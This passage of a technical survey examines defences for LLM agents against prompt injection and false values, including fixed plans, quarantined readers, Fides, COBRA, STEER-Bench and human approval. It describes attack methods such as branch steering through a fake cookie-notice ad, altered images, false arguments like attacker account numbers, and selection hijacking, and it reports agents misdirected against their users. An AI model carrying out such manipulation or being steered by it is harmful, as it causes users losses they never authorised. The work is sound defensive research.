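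Chow and colleagues also compared Baya with Untrusted Content Masking on GitLab. Both stopped all 48 attacks, but Baya completed 92.9% of 154 ordinary tasks and the masked agent completed 75.3%. Masking was also much more expensive, at $4.01 per task. Nikolić and colleagues found that masking cost at most 1.84 times as much as usual, but they compared it with the same agent without masking, and Chow and colleagues' step-by-step agents were cheaper to begin with. However, masking needs only a few dozen rules for each site, while Baya needs someone to write and maintain a whole set of functions.

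Baya's error handling is a possible weak point. If a program fails, the planner can see an error message and rewrite the program, up to three times. Mikhalev's experiment with failed software tests showed how a customer's text can end up in such a message. Chow and colleagues therefore allow only messages that the trusted functions generate, such as a note that a field is missing, and forbid any that repeat content from the site. A function that broke this rule would give an attacker a way to reach the planner, so the guarantee depends on whoever writes the functions to follow it.

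Piet and colleagues point out that if a model explored a live site to learn what it does and write functions for it, the model would also read strangers' comments. An injection in a comment could lead it to write a function labeled as fetching reviews that also sends data elsewhere, and every later program that used the function would be unsafe. They recommend that people write the functions or check them before use.

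### When the text contains the steps

For some requests, the planner cannot write a program in advance. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. The planner cannot list the actions because only the email specifies them, and anyone who can alter or imitate that email can choose them. Foerster and colleagues see this as a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and Fides. Giving the planner the full email would make the task possible but remove the protection.

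WebArena may understate how often people want this, because its tasks are mostly clear and self-contained, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that real requests often aren't. Many of the banking tasks in AgentDojo involve reading a file and following its instructions. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that planning everything first is also less suited to long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep examining results and revising its approach. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that full plans work best on highly structured websites, and step-by-step planning where the next step depends on changing data.

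Fixed programs also recover less well from small mistakes. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, a user asks for "furnture". A step-by-step agent would notice that the search found nothing and correct the spelling, while a program might report that the shop has no such products. A developer can reduce this problem by having the planner ask the user about unclear requests before it writes the program, since no untrusted text is involved at that stage.

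These objections justify keeping step-by-step agents for some work, but not for all of it. Piet and colleagues accept that such agents are better for open-ended exploration, sites that change often, and tasks across many sites. They want a fixed program to be the default, and they warn against switching automatically to an unrestricted agent when the program fails, because an attacker could then trigger the switch by causing a failure. The program could stop and explain the problem, or write a new plan from a simple error code and the user's answer. If the user agrees, it could also continue step by step with fewer permissions, such as read-only access.

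A fixed list of tasks can sometimes replace open-ended instructions. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose from tasks the planner knows how to do, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. Such an assistant could handle most of what a boss is likely to ask for. A forged email could still trigger anything on the list, so the developer should leave out actions that would be dangerous if a stranger chose them. For other requests, the assistant could show the user the email and ask what to do, so the instruction would come from the user.

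## What can a false value still do inside a fixed program?

If one of these designs works perfectly, no stranger's text can add an action to the program. The model that reads the text can return only permitted values, such as one of four categories or a whole number, but the attacker can still make it return whichever of those values they like.

The attacker can supply a false argument, which is a wrong value in an action the user authorised, such as a different account number in a payment. In selection hijacking, the attacker makes an agent pick the attacker's item from a set of candidates. In branch steering, the attacker feeds the program false observations so that it takes a harmful path already written into it.

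In all of these cases, the program runs only authorised steps, so control-flow integrity holds, but data-flow integrity fails. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines data-flow integrity as the requirement that outcomes stay within what the user authorised, even when they depend on untrusted data.

### Counting the outcomes an attacker can reach

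A developer can find the worst case by going through every value the reading model may return and working out what the program would do with it. Let *V* be the set of permitted values, and let *f(v)* be what the program does when it receives the value *v*. The attacker's reach *R* is the set of all possible results:

*R* = { *f(v)* : *v* ∈ *V* }

In version A of the shop, *v* is a category and an amount. If the category is "refund" and the amount is between €1 and €50, the code pays, which gives 50 possible payments. For any other combination, the code sends the message to staff, archives it or triggers a standard reply. The attacker can therefore reach 53 outcomes, and can choose any path through the program using the four categories alone.

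An attacker who wants a complaint to disappear only needs the classifier to label it "spam". A thief would claim €50 in each message. The shop's rules apply to one message at a time, so 100 such messages could cost the shop €5,000. The money still goes to accounts on file, so only customers can profit.

In version B, the attacker also chooses the recipient. There are now 50 possible payments for every account number the bank accepts, but the largest loss per message is still €50. The important difference is that any stranger can collect the money.

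A narrow answer limits how many outcomes an attacker can reach, because *R* cannot have more members than *V*, but it does not limit how bad those outcomes are. Suppose the shop added two yes/no questions. One asks whether the customer writes formally, and the code uses the answer to choose a greeting. The other asks whether the customer wants to close their account, and on "yes" the code deletes the account and all its orders. Both answers carry one bit, but a false answer about the account could destroy a customer's records, while one about formality is harmless.

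It is sometimes unclear whether the user authorised an outcome. The shop's code allows any refund of up to €50, so a refund for a vase that never broke follows the rules, but the shop's owner wanted to pay only customers with a real claim. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their defence, COBRA, which checks requests against rules but cannot establish that the condition behind a request was true.

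### How often the attacker gets the value they want

The assumption that an attacker can obtain any permitted value is a worst case, and one recent test found a model over which attackers had much less control. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) studied Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev receives a description of a situation and a list of options, and it returns one option along with a probability for each, rather than writing text.

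The researchers rebuilt 510 cases from an existing benchmark of attacks on agents. In each case, Jev saw a user's request and a tool result containing planted text, and usually had to choose between finishing the task, calling the same tool again and taking the action the attacker wanted. It chose the attacker's action in 9 cases, or 1.8%. The researchers then let an automated attacker see the probabilities and try 24 more versions of the text in each case. This raised the success rate to only 3.5%.

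In nearly all the successful attacks, either Jev had been close to undecided beforehand or the attacker had written most of the tool result. Only one attack succeeded in the 468 cases where Jev started with a clear preference and the planted text was only part of a longer result. Wu and Lim found this pattern after seeing the results and do not present it as a general rule. If it does hold more widely, the shop is at greater risk, because the customer writes the entire message.

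### False arguments

In Girrens and Wang's example, the payment for an invoice goes to an account that the attacker wrote on it. That account is a typical false argument. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They built 144 cases from AgentDojo's banking, chat, travel and office applications, and ran each with and without text from an attacker. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out a tool call containing the attacker's value.

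Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 93.06% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% with GPT-4o. The Qwen agent completed 90.28% of the tasks without an attack, but only 3.47% under attack. In the main example, the agent used the attacker's account number even though the correct one was in a record that the attacker could not change. The extractor in version B of the shop receives only the message, so it could not find the correct number.

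Defences that look for unexpected actions did not help much. IPIGuard, which relies on a graph of how tool calls depend on one another, let through 47.92% of the attacks with Qwen and 67.36% with GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o rate was higher than with no defence. CaMeL, which also checks where each value came from, let through 0.69% with Qwen and 2.08% with GPT-4o, but it completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. Neither model is among the strongest available, so the rates for a current one could be quite different.

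Some arguments are more dangerous than others. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) separates arguments that decide whom or what an action reaches from arguments that only supply content. An email's recipient and attachment are in the first group, as is a file's path. The email's subject and body and the file's text are in the second.

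This distinction explains much of the difference between the two versions of the shop, because the message determines who gets the money only in version B. The amount doesn't fit well in either group, since it does not change who is paid but is hardly mere content. It is easy to limit because €50 is clearly less than €80, whereas you can't tell which of two account numbers is safer by looking at them.

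Content can also do harm, since a false email body can turn a message to the right person into phishing.

An argument can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted and nobody has tampered with it, but the summary still goes to people the user did not choose.

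### Making an agent choose the wrong item

If a model scores 100 products separately and the code buys the one with the highest score, a seller needs only one false score to win. A false value has less effect when the code takes an average, because one false review barely changes the average of 100 reviews.

Nikolić and colleagues, who introduced the term "selection hijacking", looked for such weaknesses in their own design, which hides untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play an attacker who controlled every answer from the quarantined model, and examined what the attacker could do on GitLab. Most of the results only made the agent less useful. For example, a false report that an action had failed could make the agent repeat it or give up.

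Two results affected security. In one, a user asked the agent to invite a colleague to a particular repository. The agent could not see the repositories' names, so it went down the list, asked whether each was the right one, and stopped at the first "yes". A false "yes" made it send an invitation for a different repository. In the other, the user wanted to give a colleague access to a project, but the agent gave access to a stranger with a similar username.

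Each attack needs only one false yes/no answer. An invitation to the wrong repository may be little more than a nuisance, but a stranger with a developer's access could change the project's code. In both cases the attacker would have to anticipate the user's task, and in the second the stranger's account would also have to appear in the search results. The exercise assumed full control of the answers, so it did not measure how often a real model would give these false ones.

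Experiments with shopping agents indicate how easily real models change their choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested a mild form of influence, in which a seller rewrote one product's description and everything else stayed the same. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.69 percentage points on average. The change was not statistically significant for three quarters of the model and product category combinations.

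In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), openly manipulative sellers did better against weak models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, and average payments to manipulative sellers usually stayed below 1.0 out of 3.0. With some weaker models, prompt injections often redirected every payment. Two small models also paid more to sellers that appealed to authority or claimed to be popular.

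Repetition may make persuasion more effective. In *AgentLAB* (2026), attackers placed persuasive text in both search results and product pages, and a shopping agent shifted towards products costing two to three times as much. In one run it bought a shirt for $49.99 although it had seen one for $13.71.

Whether that purchase broke data-flow integrity depends on what the user asked for. If the user asked for the cheapest suitable shirt, the agent bought something the user had not authorised. If the user asked only for a sports shirt, the expensive one fits the request, and the seller has influenced the choice as advertisers try to do. A vague request authorises more outcomes, so an attacker has more outcomes to choose from.

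### Plans that branch on what is on the screen

Branch steering matters most when a program has many paths and chooses among them by reading untrusted material. Computer-use agents are an extreme case. They operate ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing, and like most web agents, they normally look at the interface before every step.

In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues showed that such an agent can work with a planner that never sees the screen. The planner writes the whole program in advance, with a branch for each situation it can anticipate. If the task is to find a weather forecast for Manchester, for example, the planner has no information about whether a browser is open or which website it shows. The program therefore has a quarantined model describe the screen, then checks whether the description fits a condition, such as "a weather website is open". Ordinary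 code runs the branch that matches the result. Other branches deal with cookie notices or with clicks that had no effect.

Such plans are far longer than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, where the agent uses text-based tools. The table gives averages per plan.

| Part of the plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |
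| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 1.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that do not run in any given execution. They help the agent handle surprises, but each is also an authorised action that a false observation could trigger. An average plan contains about 24 points where a wrong answer from a model could change which steps run.

The fixed plan made the agent less useful. The researchers report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software, but this understates the loss because it allows five attempts per task. An unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 15 steps per task, solved 109 of the tasks. The protected agent solved 31 of those (28%) on its first attempt and 62 (57%) within five. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.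 It also assumes that failed attempts do no damage, which may be wrong if the task is to send an email or make a payment.

For the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the researchers report an improvement of up to 19%, but this also depends on extra attempts. Of the 339 tasks whose results software could check automatically, the unprotected model solved 60 in one attempt, while the protected version solved 51 in one attempt and 77 within three.

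The quality of the planner mattered more than the quality of the model that read the screen. On 60 tasks, three very different screen-reading models gave success rates between 65% and 68% within five attempts. In a comparison of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest planners solved 4. Newer models would therefore probably lose less usefulness with this design.

### Two attacks that passed the cross-checks

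Foerster and colleagues then tested what a false observation could do. Their attacker controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, and knows the user's task. The attacker can also roughly predict the plan, because most browsing plans share routine steps.

Two attacks misdirected agents without adding a step to their plans. In one, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice. The plan included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's website. In the other, an altered image made the vision model choose a particular drug on a medical website instead of the database the user wanted, and the model gave a plausible reason for its choice.

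The team tried two cross-checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other had a second, independent model compare that answer with the screenshot. Both attacks got past these defences, although the structure check flagged a simple version of the fake notice in 6 of 10 runs and the second model flagged a more advanced version in 5 of 10. The altered image escaped detection even when the researchers made the checks strict enough to raise frequent false alarms.

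The checks also interrupted ordinary work. On 17 tasks without an attack, each with up to five attempts, the structure check raised a false alarm on 4 and the second model on 3. Almost all of these false alarms mistook a real cookie notice for a fake one. The samples are small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The checks also raised total token use from 1.88 times that of an unprotected agent to 6.57 times.

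A second reader can catch a model that misreads an accurate page. It is less useful when the page itself is deceptive, because both readers see the same deception. Adding readers also doesn't help when a customer lies in a message to the shop.

The harm an attacker can cause depends on what the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues rank several goals in this way.

| Attacker's goal | What the attack requires |
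|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's website | One false answer at a routine step |
| Make the task fail | One false answer that leads to a dead end |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that already includes this, a user who is logged in, and at least two false answers that fit together |
| Steal data | A plan that reads the data and later sends something, with false answers at both steps |
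| Run an action absent from the plan | Impossible by design |

The serious goals are harder to achieve on a web page because the attacker may control only one part of it. But in the shop, a single message supplies the category, the amount and, in version B, the account number, so whoever writes it can easily make all the false values consistent.

Even the first goal in the table could lead to something worse. Once the agent is on a website the attacker owns, everything it reads there may be false, and it carries out the rest of the plan using that information.

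### A benchmark built for branch steering

In October 2026, Zingrillo and colleagues, a team that includes several researchers from the January study, published STEER-Bench. It contains 101 tasks from nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medication doses. The pages use four layouts, so the results depend less on one design. An attack succeeds if the recorded actions show the harmful outcome that the researchers specified for the task.

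The benchmark has nine groups of tasks, each aimed at a different weakness. Some attacks change a value in an otherwise correct request, while others redirect the request or exploit a permission that should have ended with an earlier step. Some tasks are tested in several ways, so there are 199 attack configurations. More than half need features that other agents lack, which leaves 74 for comparing existing agents.

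The team ran each of the 74 attacks once against an ordinary agent that chooses one step at a time, and once against the fixed-plan agent from the January study. The attacks succeeded 67 times (90.5%) against the ordinary agent and 65 times (87.8%) against the fixed-plan agent. A difference of two successes is too small to show that the fixed plan helped.

The figures are close because most of these attacks don't need a new action. If the task is to pay an invoice, both agents will make a payment, and the attacker only has to change the amount or the recipient, which the fixed plan doesn't prevent. Both agents also used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to read the screen, so a false value that misled one would often mislead the other.

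The fixed plan does work against the attacks it was designed for. Zingrillo and colleagues tested the fixed-plan agent on OS-Harm, another benchmark, using 51 attacks that tried to make an agent follow planted instructions. The fixed-plan agent stopped all of them.

The results for individual groups in STEER-Bench contain one surprise.

| What the attack tries to do | Ordinary agent | Fixed-plan agent |
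|---|---|---|
| Change a value in an authorised request | 96% | 96% |
| Redirect an authorised action | 92% | 88% |
| Supply a value that should come from a trusted source | 100% | 100% |
| Use a permission left over from an earlier step | 40% | 40% |
| Cause an action outside the plan | 89% | 89% |

The attacks in the last row are surprising because a fixed plan should make them impossible. They probably work because the same planned action can have different effects. A plan for a computer-use agent may specify only a click on whatever the vision model finds, and that click can open a preview or confirm a payment, depending on the page. An attacker who controls where the agent clicks can therefore cause an effect the plan was not meant to have, without adding a click to it.

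If this is right, control-flow integrity is more useful when the actions are named tools with a clear effect. For instance, someone who moves a button cannot make a call to the shop's refund tool delete an account.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The 87.8% success rate measures how often an attack works once the attacker has everything they need, so it doesn't show how much risk a fixed-plan agent faces in everyday use. The researchers designed each task to have a harmful outcome that a false value could cause, and they put that value where the agent would read it.

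The risk in practice also depends on how many real programs contain such a path, how often attackers find it, and whether their text reaches the model at the right moment. STEER-Bench has no data on these. The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues does not provide any either, because they searched for planted instructions, not false prices or account numbers.

The results also depend on the choice of attacks and models. The team built the benchmark partly to test COBRA's separate components, so it concentrates on weaknesses COBRA is meant to address. A larger vision model might be harder to mislead than UI-TARS, which is small enough to run locally.

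The contrast with Jev shows that an attack's success depends heavily on its type. Wu and Lim's attackers wanted an action that conflicted with the user's request, which gave the model a reason to reject it, and they succeeded in 1.8% of cases. In STEER-Bench, the false value often concerns the information the agent needs, such as the amount of a payment, so even a model that reads the page accurately may return it. The shop is closer to STEER-Bench, because its program is designed to handle messages asking for small refunds.

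## What limits the damage a false value can do?

An attacker who can make the reading model return any permitted value still does not control what the program does with it. The developer can have the program record where each value came from and check that record before it acts. Computer scientists have studied this method, called information-flow control, since the 1970s.

### Trust labels

*Information-flow control*, a post by Microsoft researchers, explains the method in three steps. The program first gives every piece of data a label that records whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the program derives new data from old, it carries the labels over. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy on which calls may run.

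The two parts of the label prevent different kinds of harm. As Girrens and Wang explain, the confidentiality part, which covers who may read the data, keeps secret data from people without access. The integrity part, which covers how far the data can be trusted, keeps unreliable data out of actions that need reliable data.

When a program mixes data, the result gets the more restrictive label. Anything partly based on an untrusted source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't supposed to see them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. For a reply based on both, the permitted readers are

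{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

where ∩ stands for the people in both groups. The agent therefore may not send the reply to Marco on its own. Nobody attacked the agent in this example, so the check also helps against ordinary mistakes.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. The second lets data leave the program only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy does not stop a prompt injection, but the attacker can only make the agent send data to people who were already allowed to read it. Both policies hold however persuasive the attacker's text is, because the code that enforces them compares labels and never interprets the text.

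In version B of the shop, the account number comes from the customer's message, so the first policy would block the payment. In version A, the account number comes from the shop's own records, but the amount still comes from the message, so a literal reading of the policy would block every refund there too. The developer needs a separate rule for each argument. For example, the account number must come from a trusted source, but the amount can be untrusted if it is at most €50. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar rule for sending messages, in which the recipient must be trusted but the text can be untrusted.

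Labels also tend to spread. A model's answer may depend on anything in its prompt, so the program must label the answer with the most restrictive combination of the prompt's labels. Once a planner has read one stranger's email, all its later decisions are labelled untrusted, and the first policy blocks all its consequential actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive in this way.

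### How Fides works

Costa and colleagues designed Fides to keep the planner's context trusted for as long as possible. When a tool returns data, code compares each field's label with that of the planner's context. If a field would make the context less trusted, the code hides it in a variable, and the planner receives the other fields directly. In a banking task, for instance, it could receive the amounts and dates of past payments but not the descriptions, which strangers can write.

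As in the dual-model pattern, the planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The planner can also read the variable, but this makes its context untrusted and may rule out later actions.

When the planner asks a question, it specifies the type of answer, and Fides adds that type to the answer's label. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

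yes/no ⊑ one item from a fixed list ⊑ free text

where ⊑ means "carries no more than". The answer remains untrusted, since an attacker may have chosen it. But the developer can write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes/no answer as a basis for a consequential action and rejects untrusted free text. This is how Fides can handle the earlier task of creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting.

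Such an answer is too small to hold an instruction, but it can still be false. If a policy checked only the answer's type, a false "yes" to the shop's question about closing an account could delete the customer's records. Developers should therefore decide for each action which untrusted answers to accept.

### What the Fides results cover

Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo when its policies were on, but so did the ordinary agent when Costa and colleagues gave it the same policies. In the paper's results, every planner without policies was open to practical attacks except the one that kept every untrusted value in a variable, although the paper's summary says all of them were.

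AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks on Fides with policies on. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and excluded them. In some, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy blocked or allowed by design. In others, the attack changed only the text of an answer, for example to recommend a particular hotel. Fides does not try to prevent that, but the text keeps its untrusted label, which an interface could show to the user.

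The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice, where developers don't know which fields future attacks will use. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack in the test could come through a field they had overlooked.

More importantly for false values, the policies in the test were looser than the basic ones. For payments, the code checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but ignored the arguments' labels. A planner could pass an account number from a stranger's invoice to the payment tool in an unopened variable, and the policy would allow it. The perfect score is good evidence of control-flow integrity but little evidence of protection against false arguments. A stricter policy would block the false account number, but it would also stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice to the account printed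 on it.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed without an attack. The model was OpenAI's o1, which is now old.

| Application | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | Fides, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack (chat) | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

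Under the policies, the ordinary agent could do almost nothing useful in chat tasks, because almost everything it read made its context untrusted. Fides's task completion rate was on average about 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same policies. Travel tasks were an exception because many of their tools could run in an untrusted context, so hiding values brought little benefit and made the planner's work harder.

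### Fides in Microsoft's software

Microsoft (2026) announced on 20 May that Fides was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The feature is experimental and, according to Microsoft's documentation, works only in Python for now. The developer labels each data source and sets two rules for each tool: whether it may run after the agent has read untrusted text, and how confidential the agent's context may be when it runs. If a call breaks a rule, the program can block it or ask a person to approve it. A trial mode tracks labels without blocking anything.

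If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the program treats them as untrusted by default, which is safe. But it also treats them as public, so unlabeled private data could leak.

One of Microsoft's examples closely resembles GitLost, in which an agent posted a private file in a public comment. In Microsoft's example, a policy stops an agent that has read both untrusted text and private data from posting anything in public. This policy would have blocked the GitLost comment even if the model had not detected the attack. The researchers worked with GitHub to label data from public repositories as untrusted and data from private ones as trusted. Treating private repositories as trusted is convenient, but it would fail if an employee pasted a stranger's text into one.

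With this feature, once an untrusted bug report enters the agent's context, the rest of the run is still labeled untrusted unless the developer removes the report. The default, hiding untrusted text in variables, avoids this problem but requires a second model to read the text.

### When a false category chooses the action

Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a serious complaint as spam, and the shop's code archives it. The archive tool receives only the message's number, which the shop assigned. A check on the tool's arguments would find nothing untrusted, even though the customer's text caused the complaint to be archived.

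In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit control influence" for cases where outside text changes whether an action runs, or which action runs, but none of the text's content appears in the action itself.

Control-flow integrity does not prevent this, because archiving is part of the authorised program. Costa and colleagues prove a formal guarantee called explicit secrecy, but it doesn't cover this either, because it concerns leaks. It rules out direct flows of secret data to places an attacker can observe, though an attacker who sees which tools an agent calls could still infer something from its choices. A stronger guarantee called non-interference would prevent that, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive. Under it, an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use any tool with a visible effect.

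Fides can do more against false values than this guarantee suggests. If the planner opens an untrusted variable and then chooses a tool, the choice also becomes untrusted, and a policy can block the call. This protection does not apply where the developer has decided to accept a typed answer.

Tracking decisions in the shop would mark every action as untrusted, because the category decides all of them. A policy that blocked untrusted decisions would stop the whole program, so the developer has to list the actions that may depend on a stranger's text. Archiving a message seems acceptable because staff can restore it, while deleting an account does not.

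Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which looks for this kind of influence after an agent has finished. It records the agent's tool calls and first checks whether content from an outside source appears in a later action, even in different words. If it finds none, it gives a model the agent's original history and a copy with neutral text in place of the outside source. The model judges whether the agent would still have taken the action with the neutral text. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

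The team tested this on 400 scenarios. In half of them, an outside source influenced a sensitive action. In the 40 scenarios that required the comparison of histories, NeuroTaint detected 92.5% of cases and Fides 42.5%. Overall, NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms, while Fides missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fides, because its designers built it to block risky calls, not to explain them. Cai and colleagues also wrote the benchmark themselves.

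NeuroTaint cannot prevent a false refund, because it examines the run afterwards. It would not identify one in the shop either, because every refund there depends on a message, so the comparison would flag honest and dishonest refunds alike. It is more useful when an agent has many sources and the owner wants to find out which email led to a strange payment.

### Limits for each branch

COBRA, the defence that Zingrillo and colleagues published with STEER-Bench in October 2026, assumes that a false value may determine which branch the agent takes, and limits what each branch can do.

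The planner first writes a complete program with branches, using only the user's request and descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. Ordinary code lists the program's actions and branches, and the planner then sets limits on each branch, such as which sites it may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may send. All of this happens before the agent reads any outside text from the current task.

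While the program runs, a quarantined model reads the screen, and code uses its answer to select a branch and activate that branch's limits. The branch's permissions expire when the program leaves it. Other code checks every outgoing web request and tool call against the active limits. If a branch permits a price of $40, for example, the code blocks a request with a price of $80.

COBRA checks requests because a click alone does not show what it will do. To interpret each request, COBRA uses a list of the operations a website offers and the values each one takes. Few websites publish such a list, and without one COBRA can only limit which sites the agent contacts. In a test with 19 attacks that sent unauthorised requests, COBRA stopped all 19 when it had the lists. Without them, it stopped the 5 that contacted another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on.

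None of the 199 attack configurations in STEER-Bench succeeded against the complete system. To find out which protections mattered, the team repeated each group of attacks with one of them switched off.

| Protection switched off | Attacks | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in web requests | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on destinations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on tool calls | 15 | 67% |
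| Shared limits for web requests and tool calls | 72 | 100% |
| Trusted sources for critical values | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed site and tool descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of the planner from outside text | 9 | 67% |
| Expiry of permissions after each step | 10 | 100% |
| Limits across nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Where the rate stayed below 100%, another protection caught the remaining attacks. Each protection therefore seems necessary, at least against attacks aimed at it. In a separate check, the team wrote the correct limits for 30 tasks by hand and compared them with the planner's, which passed in 28 cases. Of the other two, one was too strict and one would have allowed an unauthorised operation. The code applies the limits reliably, but the model that writes them can get them wrong.

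COBRA kept 97% of ordinary usefulness on STEER-Bench, blocking legitimate actions in 4 of 138 attack-free runs. This figure leaves out most of the downside of planning without seeing the screen. On 361 ordinary computer tasks, with up to five attempts each, an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0%, while COBRA with the same model completed 38.8% at about twice the price per task.

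COBRA also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four benchmarks by other researchers. A single benchmark about tampered tool descriptions accounted for 1,210 of the blocked attacks, so the total is weaker evidence about false values than it may seem. Of the 23 attacks that COBRA did not block, 13 involved a dishonest tool provider that received a normal request and secretly did something else with it. Two depended on the meaning of free text, such as whether a permitted comment was offensive. The other eight were kinds of attack that COBRA is not meant to stop.

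Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge two limits that matter for the shop. COBRA does not establish that the condition for a branch is true, so it could not determine whether a vase was broken. It also does not count permitted operations, so it would treat the hundredth refund of €50 like the first. In a case the team did not test, a payment could go through twice even without an attacker, if its confirmation got lost and the program tried another route.

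COBRA can check only what appears in a web request or tool call. If an online checkout sends a list of items without the total, its checks cannot limit the price. An email program that sends messages another way avoids the checks.

### Asking a person

When code cannot determine whether a value is true, the program can ask a person. If a request leaves out a critical value, COBRA asks the user before starting the task, which it did in 20 of 22 such cases. Most agents instead ask during the task, by showing each consequential action and waiting for approval.

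*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people judge such approval requests. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approval request gives no sign of a problem.

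The team had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action and its values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's restrictions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
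| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People made much better decisions with more information, but they took about twice as long and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The last screen's advantage over the one before it could be due to chance. Real users may well do worse than these volunteers, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, and someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand has little reason to stay alert.

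This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request did not make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or time pressure rather than growing trust.

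Standing rules could reduce the number of approval requests, but they may not make people safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

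The group with rules saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but it blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than either of the other groups. Its share was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that reviewed each action separately. People could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Users in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

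In Yan's study, the people who saw the most requests blocked more than those with rules, which does not fit a simple account of fatigue. But the groups differed in several ways, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. The study suggests that people find it hard to rule out a kind of action in advance and often say yes when the agent asks.

Asking people for approval less often and more clearly still seems the best way to use their attention. Microsoft's researchers want an agent to ask only when an action would break a policy, and to show where the untrusted data came from. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a very short request such as "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing.

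Code can also do part of the checking. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Three remedies for the shop

The shop can use simpler versions of these defences. Suppose it receives 100 false claims of €50 each in one day, and the classifier and extractor accept them all.

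| Protection | Worst loss that day | Who can receive the money |
|---|---|---|
| None (version B) | €5,000 | Anyone with a bank account |
| Account on file | €5,000 | Customers |
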